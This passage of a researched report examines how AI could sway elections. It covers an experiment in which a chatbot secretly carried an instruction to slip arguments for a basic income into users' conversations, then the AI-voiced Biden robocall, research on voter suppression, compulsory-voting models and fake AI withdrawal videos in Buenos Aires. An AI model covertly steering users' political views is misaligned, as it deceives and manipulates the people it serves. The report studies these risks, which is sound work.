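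This lasted eight weeks, and everyone earned $4 for each week in which they held at least ten conversations. The chatbot had a hidden instruction to add a sentence or two about a basic income, at most once per conversation, when the discussion already touched on jobs, money, taxes, automation or poverty and the addition fitted. Otherwise, it was to leave the subject alone.

Velez and his co-authors picked a basic income because people's opinions on it should have been easy to shift. Few Americans have firm views on it, politicians from both parties have backed something similar, and many everyday questions about work and money lead towards it. AI companies might also have a reason to promote it.

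### What eight weeks achieved

The table compares each kind of persuasion with no persuasion. A standard deviation measures how spread out people's answers are, and researchers use it to compare effects measured on different scales. The brackets again show 95 per cent confidence intervals.

| | Covert, over eight weeks | Open, in one conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Views on a basic income, standard deviations | 0.034 (−0.000 to 0.069) | 0.36 (0.31 to 0.41) |
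| Support for paying every adult $1,500 a month, percentage points | 1 (−1.6 to 3.7) | 21 (16.9 to 24.9) |

One open conversation moved opinion about ten times as far as eight weeks of covert persuasion. The covert effect is statistically significant only under a one-sided test, which the researchers had announced in advance and which checks only for movement in the intended direction. The ordinary two-sided confidence interval just touches zero. The weekly surveys showed no detectable effect at any point and no sign that the effect accumulated with repetition.

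The outcome in the second row is closer to a vote, but the estimate is much less precise. The interval from −1.6 to 3.7 is compatible with no effect, a small backlash, or a shift of more than three points, enough to decide a close referendum. The experiment is good evidence that covert persuasion was far weaker than open persuasion, but weaker evidence that it moved almost nobody.

The comparison also favours the open conversation, because the researchers measured its effect minutes later, while a participant in the covert group might have last read about a basic income weeks before the survey. They had planned another survey four weeks later but dropped it because the covert effect was so small, so how much of the open effect lasted is unknown. If it faded as fast as GPT-4o's effects in the British experiments, where about 40 per cent remained after a month, it would fall from 0.36 to roughly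 0.14, which is still about four times the covert effect.

### Persuasiveness and delivery

Survey experiments guarantee that the message reaches people, and this one didn't.

The researchers had expected nearly everyone in the covert group to see at least one mention of a basic income, but after five weeks only a third had. They then added an economics story to each user's daily news digest and suggested questions about money to the home page, for all three groups. By the end, 60 per cent of the covert group had seen a mention. Velez and colleagues estimate that reaching that share without the additions would have taken another 11 weeks. Even with the additions, the subject came up in only about 3.4 per cent of the group's conversations.

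The chatbot also sometimes mentioned a basic income without making an argument. It could work in arguments for the policy more easily than arguments against it, and its objections often began by conceding the policy's benefits. Among people who answered the final survey, the hidden instruction raised by 51 percentage points the share who had encountered at least one argument for the assigned side.

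If the instruction affected only the people who encountered an argument because of it, its effect on them was about 0.034 ÷ 0.51, or 0.07 standard deviations. Failed delivery therefore accounts for a factor of about two in the tenfold gap. The remaining factor of five must come from a weaker message, the effect fading, or both.

The covert message was certainly weaker. In a typical covert conversation, the sentences that named a basic income totaled 54 words, compared with 212 in a typical open one. The covert effect also seems to have faded before the final survey. Among people whose conversations had offered an opening for persuasion within a day of that survey, the effect was 0.099, about three times the average, although their own choice of topics put them in this group.

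More frequent exposure didn't clearly make the chatbot more persuasive. The researchers used each person's earlier conversations to predict how many chances the chatbot would get to persuade them. The third of participants with the most predicted chances had an average of 1.87 conversations in which the chatbot attempted persuasion, compared with 0.78 in the bottom third, but they were no more persuaded. The difference was only about one conversation in eight weeks, so this is a poor test of the effect of heavy repetition.

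A pilot on the same platform suggests that secrecy isn't the main obstacle to persuasion. The researchers paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot, and secretly told it either to defend social media's effect on mental health or to give a balanced account. The one-sided version moved opinion by 0.17 standard deviations, five times the covert effect in the main experiment. The effect fell to about 0.10 after three weeks and almost zero after nine. The pilot covered a different subject and wasn't preregistered, but it shows that a hidden instruction can work reasonably well when people have a reason to raise the topic.

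A company could try to solve the delivery problem by pushing harder, but users notice. Even the restrained, covert chatbot slightly increased people's sense that it was trying to persuade them (by 0.13 standard deviations) and made them slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it. The open chatbot increased the sense of being persuaded by 1.55 standard deviations. People in the covert group still trusted the platform as much as everyone else and sent about as many messages. But the researchers were paying them to keep chatting, so this is weak evidence about whether real customers would leave.

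### Would it be different with a candidate?

A basic income wasn't on anyone's ballot. No party was telling its voters what to think about it, and no rival campaign was answering the chatbot. This probably made opinions easier to change than they would be in a Senate race.

The main evidence from real campaigns is older than modern chatbots. *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2017), the meta-analysis on which Simon and Altay's sceptical case partly rests, pooled field experiments on letters, phone calls, doorstep visits and advertising. In the last two months before a general election, the average effect on candidate choice was 0.13 percentage points, or about one voter in 800, with an interval from −0.29 to 0.55 points.

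Poor delivery doesn't explain this result. In the nine studies that Kalla and Broockman added, canvassers mostly spoke to voters face to face, and the analysis covered only people who had opened the door. Pooling these with earlier studies of personal contact gave an effect of 0.58 points (−0.50 to 1.66), which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

In late August 2016, canvassing in Ohio raised support for the Democratic Senate candidate by 0.12 standard deviations, or about six percentage points. That effect had disappeared by election day, and the same canvassing closer to the vote had no detectable effect on the Senate race. The two researchers suggest that party labels and competing messages outweigh any single contact late in a campaign, when voters have already heard most of what they want to remember.

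Campaigns do better where there are no party labels. The average effect on ballot measures was 3.2 points (1.4 to 5.0). In primaries, where candidates of the same party compete, it was 4.5 points, but the interval was wide (−1.4 to 10.4). The basic income experiment resembles a ballot measure more than a general election, so its results are more likely to overstate than understate how much a covert chatbot could help a well-known candidate.

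Voters can still be persuaded. In a later paper, *When and Why Are Campaigns' Persuasive Effects Small?*, Broockman and Kalla (2023) tested 291 messages on 113,742 people during the 2020 presidential race. Voters were easier to persuade about a candidate they knew less about, and messages with more information worked better. Some people even abandoned their own party's candidate. This fits the larger chatbot effects in Canada and Poland, and suggests that chatbots are more likely to matter in low-profile contests, such as those for judges or county offices. These were survey experiments, though, so they didn't test whether the messages would reach voters in a real campaign either.

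Research on social media has measured delivery and effect together. In *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram*, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2026) removed political ads from some users' feeds for the six weeks before the 2020 American election. The experiments, with 36,906 people on Facebook and 25,925 on Instagram, found no detectable effect on turnout or on how people viewed the candidates. The ads may still have been worth buying, because an effect too small for even a very large experiment to detect can still gain votes cheaply. According to a research summary from the Cato Institute, an American think tank, $1,000 of ads could have gained at most 30 net votes, compared with an earlier estimate of 6 votes for television.

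### How often voters bring up elections

A covert campaign for a candidate would also have fewer opportunities. On the experimental platform, economic problems came up in 1.8 per cent of conversations, immigration in 0.3 per cent and abortion in 0.04 per cent. The midterm elections, then weeks away, came up in 0.74 per cent. Velez and colleagues cite a similar figure from Anthropic for its chatbot Claude. In late September 2026, about 0.51 per cent of American conversations with Claude were about elections or voting, and 0.01 per cent asked for a voting recommendation.

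Other data also indicate that people seldom use chatbots this way. *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude* ranks politics 66th of 189 topics, next to home furnishing, and only 3 per cent of the political conversations ended in advice or a recommendation. In *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 89.5 per cent of users' requests on political subjects were for information, help with writing or work on documents.

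But a small share of conversations can involve a large share of voters. The 0.74 per cent on the experimental platform amounted to 1,501 conversations among 3,160 people, or nearly one for every two participants in eight weeks, though some people will have had several and many none. Interest also rises when there is something to vote on. The share of political conversations with Claude rose by about 20 per cent in states that held primaries in May.

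Surveys, which count people instead of conversations, give much higher numbers. The AI Security Institute, a British government body, surveyed 2,499 adults around the 2024 general election for *Do chatbots inform or misinform voters?*. Of those who used chatbots, 32 per cent had asked for information relevant to their vote, equivalent to 13 per cent of everyone eligible to vote. In the United States, 15 per cent of voters in a May 2026 survey planned to get political information from a chatbot, according to *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* (2026).

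These voters ask a chatbot for advice, so no campaign has to find them or hold their attention. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes a Democrat in the Los Angeles mayoral primary who feared that the Republican Spencer Pratt would take one of the two places in the final round. She asked Claude for strategic voting options, and it advised her to vote for the incumbent, Karen Bass, instead of the council member Nithya Raman. Bass and Raman both advanced, and Pratt didn't. A hidden instruction in that chatbot would have reached her while she was deciding how to vote.

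The evidence on what people learn from asking chatbots questions is more reassuring. In randomised trials with 2,858 people, the AI Security Institute had participants research subjects such as immigration and vaccines with either a chatbot or a search engine. Belief in true statements rose and belief in false ones fell, by almost the same amount with both tools. This held even when the researchers told the chatbot to be persuasive.

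The trials don't settle whether a chatbot can change a vote, because a voter may hear only one side even if everything the chatbot says is true. They also tested a few models in short sessions on well-known issues with plenty of good information. Practical questions about a particular election may be harder. McQue (2026), in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, reports that chatbots were getting voting facts wrong before the American midterms.

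### A district of 100,000 voters

Suppose 100,000 people vote in a district and candidate A leads candidate B by 1,000 votes. Some of the voters have an openly persuasive conversation with a chatbot that favours B. The table shows how many votes B gains, depending on how many people have the conversation and how well it works.

The four effects come from real measurements. Personal contact late in an American general election gained about 0.6 points. Chatbots gained about 2 points in the American presidential experiment and about 6 in Canada, and the open conversation about a basic income gained 21.

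| Share who have the conversation | 0.6 points | 2 points | 6 points | 21 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (1,000 people) | 6 | 20 | 60 | 210 |
| 5% (5,000 people) | 30 | 100 | 300 | 1,050 |
| 13% (13,000 people) | 78 | 260 | 780 | 2,730 |
| 50% (50,000 people) | 300 | 1,000 | 3,000 | 10,500 |

If every vote B gains is a switch from A, B needs 501 of them to win. That takes conversations with 84 per cent of the district at the doorstep effect of 0.6 points, 25 per cent at 2 points, about 8 per cent at 6 points, and 2.4 per cent at 21 points. If the votes come from a third candidate instead, B needs 1,001 and all of these shares double, so an effect of 0.6 points would require more people than the district has. The shares double again if half of the effect fades before polling day.

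The last column is the least realistic. It comes from an experiment on a policy question, in which everyone heard an argument against their own view. But a chatbot that favoured B would spend much of its time talking to people who already supported B.

The 13 per cent row matches the share of British voters who consulted chatbots about their choice, but it assumes that all those chatbots argue for B. If an attacker controlled one service that handled a third of the conversations, the Canadian effect would produce 260 switches, about half of what B needs.

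Covert persuasion can reach more people because they don't have to ask about the election first. About 24 per cent of American adults use a chatbot daily, according to Pew Research Center's *About a quarter of U.S. adults use chatbots daily* (2026). Suppose the same share of the district's voters do, that these daily users all use the same compromised chatbot, and that half of them support A. If the effect is one point, as in the eight-week experiment, 120 of the 12,000 daily users who support A would switch. At 3.7 points, the top of the experiment's interval, 444 would switch, which would overturn a lead of up to 887 votes but not one of 1,000.

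## The New Hampshire robocall and the effect of compulsory voting

A campaign that can't win voters over can still try to keep its opponent's supporters at home. On Sunday 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's Democratic presidential primary, thousands of people in the state got a phone call from what sounded like President Biden. The voice used "malarkey", one of his favourite words, and said, "It's important that you save your vote for the November election." An AI program had generated the voice, and Biden had nothing to do with the call. The advice was false, since voting in a primary doesn't stop anyone from voting in November.

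### Who made the calls and what happened to him

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American phone networks, reconstructed the operation from emails, payment records and an interview with its organiser, the political consultant Steve Kramer. According to the FCC's *Forfeiture Order* (2024), Kramer wrote the script, and an acquaintance made the recording for $150 with software from ElevenLabs. Kramer then hired a firm to place the robocalls (automated calls that play a recorded message) and gave it a list of people he described as registered Democrats who had voted before. The firm placed 9,581 calls in about an hour.

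On Kramer's instructions, the calls displayed the phone number of a former state party chair who was leading a campaign for voters to write in Biden's name, which wasn't on the ballot. At Biden's request, the Democratic National Committee had taken away New Hampshire's traditional early place in the calendar, and he stayed out of the contest. Biden would therefore most likely have lost a vote whenever someone obeyed the fake Biden in the call.

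Kramer had a contract to get Dean Phillips, one of Biden's challengers, onto the ballot in two other states, but he said the Phillips campaign knew nothing about the calls. He claimed he wanted to alarm people about AI, and recalled thinking, "This is going to be my one good deed this year" (Ramer, 2025, *New Hampshire jury acquits consultant behind AI robocalls mimicking Biden*).

Using the former chair's phone number made the robocalls more believable, but it also exposed them because puzzled recipients called back. The first did so at about 6:17 p.m., minutes after the robocalls began, and ten more had called by eight. The former chair left a dinner to respond, contacted the state attorney general's office the next morning and kept correcting the story until election day. News outlets were covering the robocalls by Monday.

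The FCC fined Kramer $6 million. It counted $1,000 for each of 3,000 calls it had verified, then doubled the total because of the gravity of the case. Lingo Telecom, which put the calls onto the phone network, settled for $1 million. Kramer told the Associated Press that he wouldn't pay.

The New Hampshire Department of Justice brought 13 felony counts of voter suppression and 13 lesser counts of impersonating a candidate in May 2024. The defendant faced 11 of each at trial in June 2025, and the jury acquitted him of them all. His lawyers had argued that the suppression law didn't apply because the primary was a meaningless straw poll that the national party hadn't approved. They also argued that the message never gave Biden's name and that Biden wasn't a declared candidate. These arguments depend heavily on the odd status of that primary, so the acquittal is weak evidence of how a jury would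 treat the same call before a general election.

To fine Kramer, the FCC had to establish that he meant to defraud or cause harm, but it didn't have to show that anybody stayed home. As a result, the public knows a great deal about his plan but almost nothing about its effect. The 9,581 calls include some that went to answering machines, and Kramer put the number of people at 5,000. Biden won on write-in votes, so the calls didn't defeat him, but they may have reduced his support. American states record who voted, so a researcher with Kramer's list could compare turnout among the people on it with turnout among similar Democrats who got no call.

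### Do such messages keep people at home?

False voting instructions by phone predate the use of AI. *Keeping Out the Vote* (Barton, 2012) describes roughly 15,000 automated calls to Democrats in Maryland in November 2010, while the polls were still open. A woman's voice told them that their side had already succeeded and "the only thing left is to watch it on TV tonight." A firm working for the Republican candidate for governor had paid for the calls. Kramer also used automated calls, but with AI he could imitate a president's voice.

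Experiments on this are rare because a researcher who misleads real voters may deprive them of their vote, which some states treat as a crime. Barton first asked to use a student government election, but his university refused to let him "tamper" with it. He instead held a mock online vote on a campus during Virginia's 2009 election for governor, with a $1,000 lottery for participants. Some students received an official-looking message with false information about when the election was.

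Turnout was about 12 per cent in the control group and about 6 per cent in the misinformed group. The experiment had only 380 participants, split into at least three groups, so the gap amounts to about eight votes or fewer if the groups were equal in size. A gap that large would arise by chance about one time in ten even if the message had no effect. The effect appeared among students of subjects unrelated to politics, while those studying politics or government voted at the same rate with or without the false message. Among people warned about misinformation beforehand, the false message made no clear difference.

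A mock election is also easy to disrupt, because few people care about it and the news doesn't report its date. In real elections, according to Barton's review of earlier field experiments, direct personal contact raises turnout more than impersonal contact does, and adding practical details such as the location of the polling place generally makes no difference. A recorded call is a very impersonal form of contact. These findings are only indirect evidence about deceptive robocalls, because the experiments tried to raise turnout with true information, and a false date might lower turnout more than a correct one raises it.

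The best evidence that suppression works in a real election comes from a study of Facebook ads. In *Targeted Digital Voter Suppression Efforts Likely Decrease Voter Turnout*, Kim, Dahlke and colleagues (2026) used a browser tool to record the ads that more than 10,000 Americans saw in the six weeks before the 2016 election, and checked official records to see who had voted. They classed 59,771 ads as suppression. Some advertisers used "Martin Luther King Jr." as a keyword to find nonwhite voters. People who saw suppression ads were about 1.9 per cent less likely to vote than people who didn't, according to On Wisconsin, the alumni magazine of Kim's university.

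Kim thinks this kind of attack is easier than persuasion. She said in UW–Madison's *Digital vote suppression efforts are targeting marginalized groups, report warns* that it's hard to convert people but "it's easy to suppress turnout" among marginalised groups. Her study is a reason to take the idea seriously, but nobody assigned the ads at random. If advertisers targeted people who were already unlikely to vote, those people would have voted less even without the ads. The researchers adjusted for 35 characteristics, but this helps only to the extent that those characteristics capture what the advertisers knew. Their definition of suppression is also broad. It includes calls to boycott the election and deceptive messages, but also promotion of third parties and attacks on a candidate on the voter's own side, both of which are ordinary campaigning.

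Randomised studies of online advertising have found less. Allcott and colleagues detected no effect on turnout when they removed political ads from people's feeds in 2020. Aggarwal (2023) tested an entire $8.9 million campaign, with 754 ads per voter, and found small effects. These results don't quite contradict Kim's. A feed contains ads that encourage voting and ads that discourage it, so removing both could leave turnout unchanged even if each kind worked.

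Messages can also lower turnout unintentionally. Before the 2022 midterm elections, Cao and Athey (2024), in *Voter Confidence and Electoral Participation*, told some of 14,000 voters about the role of both parties in overseeing the count. Trust in the election rose by 5 percentage points, but turnout fell by 1.4 points, mostly among moderate Republicans. Cao and Athey suggest that reassured voters felt less need to take part. Kramer's script appealed to a similar feeling by telling Democrats that their votes would matter in November, not on Tuesday. Such messages may have little effect in a high-profile election, though. *Can addressing integrity concerns about mail balloting increase turnout* found that letters to Californians about ballot safeguards made no difference to turnout in the 2020 presidential election.

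If Kramer's 9,581 calls had been as effective as the ads in Kim's study, they would have kept about 180 people at home, assuming Kim's figure is in percentage points. At the rate in Barton's mock election, the number would be about 575. Both estimates are probably too high, because they assume that every call reached a different person who listened to it, and because Kramer picked people with a record of voting. Those people are probably more like the politics students in Barton's study, who were unaffected, than like the other participants.

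### What a fine does to the attacker's choices

*Varieties of Clientelism* (Gans-Morse, Mazzuca and Nichter, 2014) models how a fine for not voting changes what a political machine will pay for. A political machine is a party organisation that hands out money or goods in return for political support. It can pay an opponent to switch sides (vote buying), an opponent to stay at home (abstention buying), an idle supporter to turn out (turnout buying), or a nonvoter who doesn't favour the party to turn out and vote for it (double persuasion). Vote buying, like any switch, is worth two net votes, and each of the others is worth one.

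In the model, each citizen *i* has a political position *x*<sub>i</sub> and a net cost of voting *c*<sub>i</sub>. The cost covers travel and lost wages, minus whatever abstaining would cost, including any fine. The value of voting for party *P*, whose position is *x*<sub>P</sub>, is

−|*x*<sub>P</sub> − *x*<sub>i</sub>| − *c*<sub>i</sub>

and the value of staying at home is zero. People vote for the nearer party if doing so is worth at least zero to them. A bribe has to make up the difference between what a person would have done and what the machine wants.

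Suppose the opposition stands at −10 and the machine at +10, and a woman at −6 has a net voting cost of −7 because her sense of duty outweighs the trouble of voting. Voting for the opposition is worth −4 + 7 = 3 to her, so she will stay at home for $3. Voting for the machine is worth −16 + 7 = −9, so it takes $12 to make her switch. Now suppose the state introduces a $5 fine for not voting.

| | No fine | $5 fine |
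|---|---|---|
| Price of keeping her at home | $3 | $8 |
| Price per net vote | $3 | $8 |
| Price of switching her vote | $12 | $12 |
| Price per net vote | $6 | $6 |

Without the fine, the machine would do better to pay her to stay home than to buy her vote. The fine reverses this because it raises the price of her abstention by the full amount of the fine but doesn't change the price of getting her to switch her vote, since she owes nothing if she goes to the polls, whichever way she votes.

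Turnout buying declines because many of the machine's supporters who used to stay home now vote without a bribe. The fine also brings out people who slightly prefer the opposition. Their votes are cheap because they barely care which party wins, so the machine shifts money into buying them and away from the other three strategies.

Some evidence suggests that compulsory voting encourages vote buying. In a survey of more than 37,000 people across the Americas, 10.9 per cent of respondents in countries with compulsory voting reported being offered goods or favours for their votes, compared with 5.3 per cent elsewhere. Those countries differ in many other ways, so an experiment in Peru is more informative. In 2006 the government cut the penalty for not voting from about $50 to as little as $6 in the poorest districts, but hardly anyone noticed. The economist Gianmarco León told randomly chosen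 voters about the change. Turnout fell, and the lower cost of abstaining reduced vote buying by 20 per cent.

### From bribery to deception

The net vote calculation is the same for a lie as for a bribe. A fine for not voting should also weaken any message that merely discourages people, because an Australian who is convinced that the election is pointless still faces a fine if she stays home. Kramer's script would also make little sense to her, because it treats this week's vote as optional.

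The model's prices apply less well to robocalls. A political machine pays voters one by one from a limited budget, so it has to choose between strategies. A recorded call costs roughly the same whatever the recording contains, and whoever can send a discouraging message can probably send a persuasive one too. The model therefore gives a good reason to expect less suppression under compulsory voting, but a much weaker one to expect more AI persuasion. A political machine also knows its neighbourhood well enough to tell who would accept $3, while a stranger with a phone list mostly lacks that knowledge and may keep some of his own supporters at home.

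The secret ballot pushes bribers from buying votes towards buying abstention, because they need to check that a voter kept the bargain and can observe whether she went to the polls but not how she voted. After New York introduced the secret ballot, a Democratic state chairman explained the appeal of paying people to abstain: "if he stays home you know you have got the worth of your money." Someone who deceives voters has no bargain to enforce, so secrecy doesn't give him the same reason to prefer keeping them home over changing their votes.

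The model also assumes that people know the penalty for abstaining. The Peruvian experiment shows how much that assumption matters, because León changed people's behaviour by telling them that the government had already cut the fine. His information was true, but a convincing lie about the fine could presumably have the same effect. A fine also gives people a reason to look up the election date, but it doesn't help someone who never doubts the false date they were given.

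### How much the law raises turnout

A fine for not voting protects an election against attempts to discourage voters only to the extent that people respond to the fine. Natural experiments, in which a change of law or a legal cut-off happens to create comparable groups, give some idea of how strongly they respond.

Australia's states adopted compulsory voting at different times, so Fowler (2013), in *Electoral and Policy Consequences of Voter Turnout*, could compare states that had it with those that didn't yet. He estimated that compulsory voting raised turnout by 24 percentage points and the Labor Party's vote share by 7 to 10 points.

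Voting in Brazil is compulsory for literate citizens aged 18 to 69 and optional for those aged 16, 17, or 70 and over. Cepaluni and Hidalgo (2015), in *Compulsory Voting Can Increase Political Inequality*, used the records of more than 140 million registered voters to compare people whose birthdays fell just before and just after the 2012 municipal elections. People who turn 70 the day before an election are very similar to people who turn 70 the day after, but only the second group has to vote. The table shows how many percentage points compulsory voting added to turnout.

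| | Everyone | Finished primary school | Did not finish |
|---|---|---|---|
| At 18 | 11.7 | 14.4 | 5.7 |
| At 70 | 4.4 | 6.7 | 3.4 |

The difference between education groups comes from the penalties. The fine was only about $1.60, but a person who doesn't pay it can't get a passport, take a civil service exam, enrol at a public university or borrow from a state bank. In a survey, only about 15 per cent of Brazilians had used any of these services in the previous three years, and they were mostly the better educated. The law therefore gives a lawyer who travels abroad a much stronger reason to vote than it gives a farm labourer. A message discouraging people from voting would be more effective among poorer voters, which would help whichever side they tend to oppose.

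The effect at age 70, when the duty to vote ends, probably understates what the law does. About 81 per cent of people at that age would vote without the duty, but they have lived under it for decades and keep the habit of voting after it ends. That habit also offers some protection against voter suppression, because a lie about the law wouldn't remove it.

Even light enforcement can raise turnout. Austria's nine states changed their laws at different times between 1949 and 2010, and Hoffman, León and Lombardi found in *Compulsory Voting, Turnout, and Government Spending* that weakly enforced fines raised turnout by about 10 percentage points. Australia's fine was A$20 in both 1984 and 2020, according to The Australia Institute's *Compulsory voting* (2020), although inflation had eroded most of its value. The fine was still A$20 at the 2025 election, when turnout was 90.67 per cent, according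 to International IDEA's *Parliamentary Elections, 3 May 2025*. So small a fine would persuade few people to vote by itself, so habit and a general belief that people ought to vote must account for much of that turnout.

Even where voting is compulsory, local turnout can be much lower than the national average. In 2022, only 67 per cent of enrolled voters took part in Lingiari, the Australian electoral division with the largest share of Indigenous residents, compared with about 90 per cent nationally, according to the Parliament of Australia. Many voters there live far from a polling place and depend on mobile polling teams, and critics say officials publicise the teams' visits poorly. In the Buenos Aires city election of May 2025, barely half of the electorate voted, although voting is compulsory there. In places like these, an attacker faces conditions closer to those under voluntary voting.

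### Are reluctant voters easier to persuade?

Compulsory voting may make it harder to use AI to keep people from voting, but it also brings in people who would rather not vote, and they may be easy to mislead.

Some evidence supports this. In Austria, people who voted because of the compulsory voting law were more likely to be non-partisan, uninterested in politics and poorly informed. Barton's false message affected the students with less connection to politics. Broockman and Kalla found that voters were easier to persuade about a candidate they knew less about. Together, these results suggest that a reluctant voter is a better target than an enthusiast, although none of the studies tested persuasion on people who vote only because they must.

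But poorly informed people don't necessarily vote at random. Fowler's estimates imply that Australia's new voters strongly favoured Labor. Suppose that turnout rose from 65 to 89 per cent, that Labor had 45 per cent of the vote beforehand, and that existing voters didn't change their minds. For Labor's share to rise by 7 points, about 71 per cent of the new voters must have chosen it. A 10-point rise requires about 82 per cent. *Does compulsory voting increase support for leftist policy* similarly estimates that compulsory voting with sanctions increased support for left-wing positions in Swiss referendums by up to 20 points. People who vote as a bloc, presumably because of their work and income, may be hard to sway with an AI-generated video.

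Austria is harder to interpret, because turnout rose without any detectable change in election results or government spending. The new voters may have had the same preferences as everyone else, or they may have chosen with so little conviction that their votes cancelled out. The worry about persuasion applies mainly to the second possibility, because persuasion could move people without firm preferences in the same direction. Vote totals can show whether the group leaned one way, but not how consistent each person's choice was.

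Even if reluctant voters are easier to persuade, an attacker gains less from them than one might expect. Suppose candidate A leads B by one percentage point in an electorate of one million, both when 800,000 people vote voluntarily and when compulsory voting adds another 100,000. A message reaches 10 per cent of the regular voters and switches 2 in every 100 of them from A to B. The reluctant voters are twice as persuadable, so the message switches 4 in every 100 of those it reaches.

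| | Voluntary voting | Compulsory voting, same reach | Compulsory voting, half the reach among reluctant voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's lead in votes | 8,000 | 9,000 | 9,000 |
| Voters who switch to B | 1,600 | 2,000 | 1,800 |
| Share of the lead that disappears | 40% | 44% | 40% |

The larger electorate gives the attacker more switched votes but also a larger lead to overcome. If the reluctant voters see only half as much political material as the others, which seems likely for people who avoid politics, the attacker's advantage disappears. These numbers are invented, and the result would favour the attacker more if the reluctant voters were three or four times as persuadable as the others. But compulsory voting also means the attacker can no longer count on discouragement to keep A's supporters at home, though Lin and colleagues' chatbots failed to lower opponents' stated chance of voting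 even where voting is voluntary.

### False exemptions, wrong dates and spoiled ballots

Where voting is compulsory, an attacker can still lie about the duty itself. They could claim that the government has abolished the fine, that the election is on another day or that certain people are exempt. Claims about exemptions may be the most believable, because real exemptions exist and can be complicated. In Brazil, the duty depends on age and literacy, and officials can excuse a person who is ill or travelling.

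Brazil's age limits also give a rough idea of how much such a lie could reduce turnout. Turnout falls by 4.4 percentage points when the duty to vote ends at 70, so if an attacker convinced 10,000 people aged 69 that they were already exempt, perhaps 440 would stay at home. Among 10,000 people aged 18, the figure could be as high as 1,170, although part of the effect at that age comes from young people who never register. These estimates assume that everyone believes the lie, but a message that reaches 10,000 people will persuade only some of them.

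Election officials have a good chance of countering these lies because claims about voting, unlike most political claims, are plainly true or false. The Australian Electoral Commission keeps a public register of false claims about voting and issues videos that warn people about common ones in advance. The warning in Barton's experiment seemed to remove the effect of the false message, but the experiment was very small, and the Parliament of Australia's account of the commission's work describes the evidence for advance warnings as limited. Enforcing compulsory voting may also help, because if officials ask non-voters why they didn't vote, a successful deception will show up in the answers, though only after the election.

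An attacker can also get around the fine by urging people to turn up and leave the ballot blank or spoil it. Officials can record who voted, but the secret ballot prevents them from knowing how people marked their ballots. If a voter would have supported A, her blank or spoiled ballot shrinks A's lead by one vote, just as an abstention would. Gans-Morse and colleagues' model omits this option because everyone in it who goes to the polls votes for one of the two parties.

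Someone who votes only to avoid the fine should be much easier to persuade to cast an invalid ballot than a committed supporter. Australians call these ballots informal, and a campaign to increase them would be hard to detect among honest mistakes. Informal voting rises with the length and complexity of the ballot, and it's more common in areas with many new citizens and low English literacy. When the parliamentary account appeared, the electoral commission's last published analysis of why people cast informal votes was almost a decade old, so nobody had a recent baseline for detecting an increase in deliberate ones.

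## Fake candidate withdrawals in Buenos Aires and Ireland

A voter who is determined to turn out can still abandon her preferred candidate if she believes the candidate has withdrawn. In 2025, AI-generated videos falsely reported the withdrawal of two candidates. In Buenos Aires, a fake party leader announced that he was withdrawing his own candidate and asked her supporters to back a rival. In Ireland, a fake newsreader announced that the front-runner had withdrawn and the election was cancelled.

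### The fake Macri video

On 18 May 2025, Buenos Aires elected half of its 60-seat city legislature. PRO, the conservative party of former president Mauricio Macri, hadn't lost there in 18 years, according to El Cronista. Silvia Lospennato headed its list. Its main competitor on the right was President Javier Milei's party, La Libertad Avanza. Milei's spokesman, Manuel Adorni, headed that party's list, and Leandro Santoro headed the list of the left-leaning Peronists.

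The day before the vote, a video spread on X in which an AI-generated Macri said he had withdrawn Lospennato to "stop Kirchnerism [the Peronist left] from winning" and urged people to vote for Adorni. A second fake showed Lospennato stepping down and endorsing Adorni, according to the Buenos Aires Herald's *Mauricio Macri denounces deepfake AI videos spread by pro-Milei trolls*.

The Buenos Aires Times opinion column *From 'Caputito' to 'Fat Dan'* (2025) traces the first post to an influencer close to Milei's strategist and reports that Milei also shared the video. Milei later said "it was clear it was a joke". Adorni objected to PRO blaming his party.

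The city electoral court's ruling, Tribunal Electoral de la Ciudad de Buenos Aires' *Jarvis, Ezequiel Edgardo sobre causas electorales* (2025), gives the timing of the official response. PRO's lawyers complained at 10:57 p.m. on Saturday. The court confirmed that the video was on nine X accounts, and between 2:43 and 2:49 a.m. on election day the judges signed an order giving X two hours from notification to delete the posts. PRO's lawyers had to draft and deliver the notice themselves. Even if they did so at once, the deadline would have fallen shortly before 5 a.m. According to a La Nación report in the AI Incident Database, the video began spreading on Saturday afternoon, so it could have circulated for about half a day by then.

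The judges could call the video false without a forensic analysis. The court's own records showed that Lospennato had not resigned, and Macri had denied the story on his verified account. Most political claims are much harder to disprove than a false withdrawal.

### Could it have put Adorni first?

Adorni's list won 30.14 per cent of the vote and Santoro's 27.36, while Lospennato came third with 15.9. Skopeliti (2025) reported in *Javier Milei's party comes first in Buenos Aires election upset* that only 53 per cent of the city's 2.5 million eligible voters, or about 1.3 million people, took part.

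Each PRO supporter who switched to Adorni because of the fake Macri video would have added two votes to his lead over Lospennato and one to his lead over Santoro. Adorni beat Santoro by 2.78 points, or roughly 37,000 votes. The video therefore put Adorni in first place if it switched more than that number of PRO supporters, about 15 per cent of the people who had planned to vote for Lospennato. To cause her to finish behind Adorni, it would have had to switch about 94,000 people, or 31 per cent of her supporters.

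If one in five of the Lospennato supporters who saw the video believed it and switched, producing 37,000 switches would have required about 185,000 of her supporters, or three-quarters of them, to see it. If half of those who saw it had switched, 74,000 would have been enough. The court listed accounts rather than viewers, so we can't tell from its ruling how close the real audience came to either figure.

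Several things would have limited how many votes the video changed. Macri's denial spread on the same platform, and PRO's leaders held a press conference on Sunday morning. Lospennato's list was still available at the polls, so deceived supporters who went to vote had a last chance to notice the mistake. La Libertad Avanza also more than doubled its 2023 vote share, gaining at least 15 points, and a video from the final night is unlikely to explain most of that gain.

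The city shared out 30 seats roughly in proportion to votes, with no bonus for finishing first, and there were about 44,000 votes per seat. A fake that moved 37,000 votes from PRO to La Libertad Avanza would therefore have changed which party the newspapers reported as the winner, but probably only about one seat in the legislature. A much smaller shift could also have moved a seat if two lists were nearly tied for the last one. First place still mattered politically, because it strengthened Milei's party against both PRO and the Peronists before the national elections in October.

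The fake video suited Buenos Aires, where voting is compulsory. A PRO supporter who believed it but still felt obliged to vote would need another candidate, and the fake Macri named Adorni. But turnout was 53 per cent, so the obligation was clearly weak, as expected from research on enforcement. Some of Lospennato's supporters may have believed the video, disliked Adorni and stayed at home, but nobody can distinguish them from the many people who stayed at home for other reasons.

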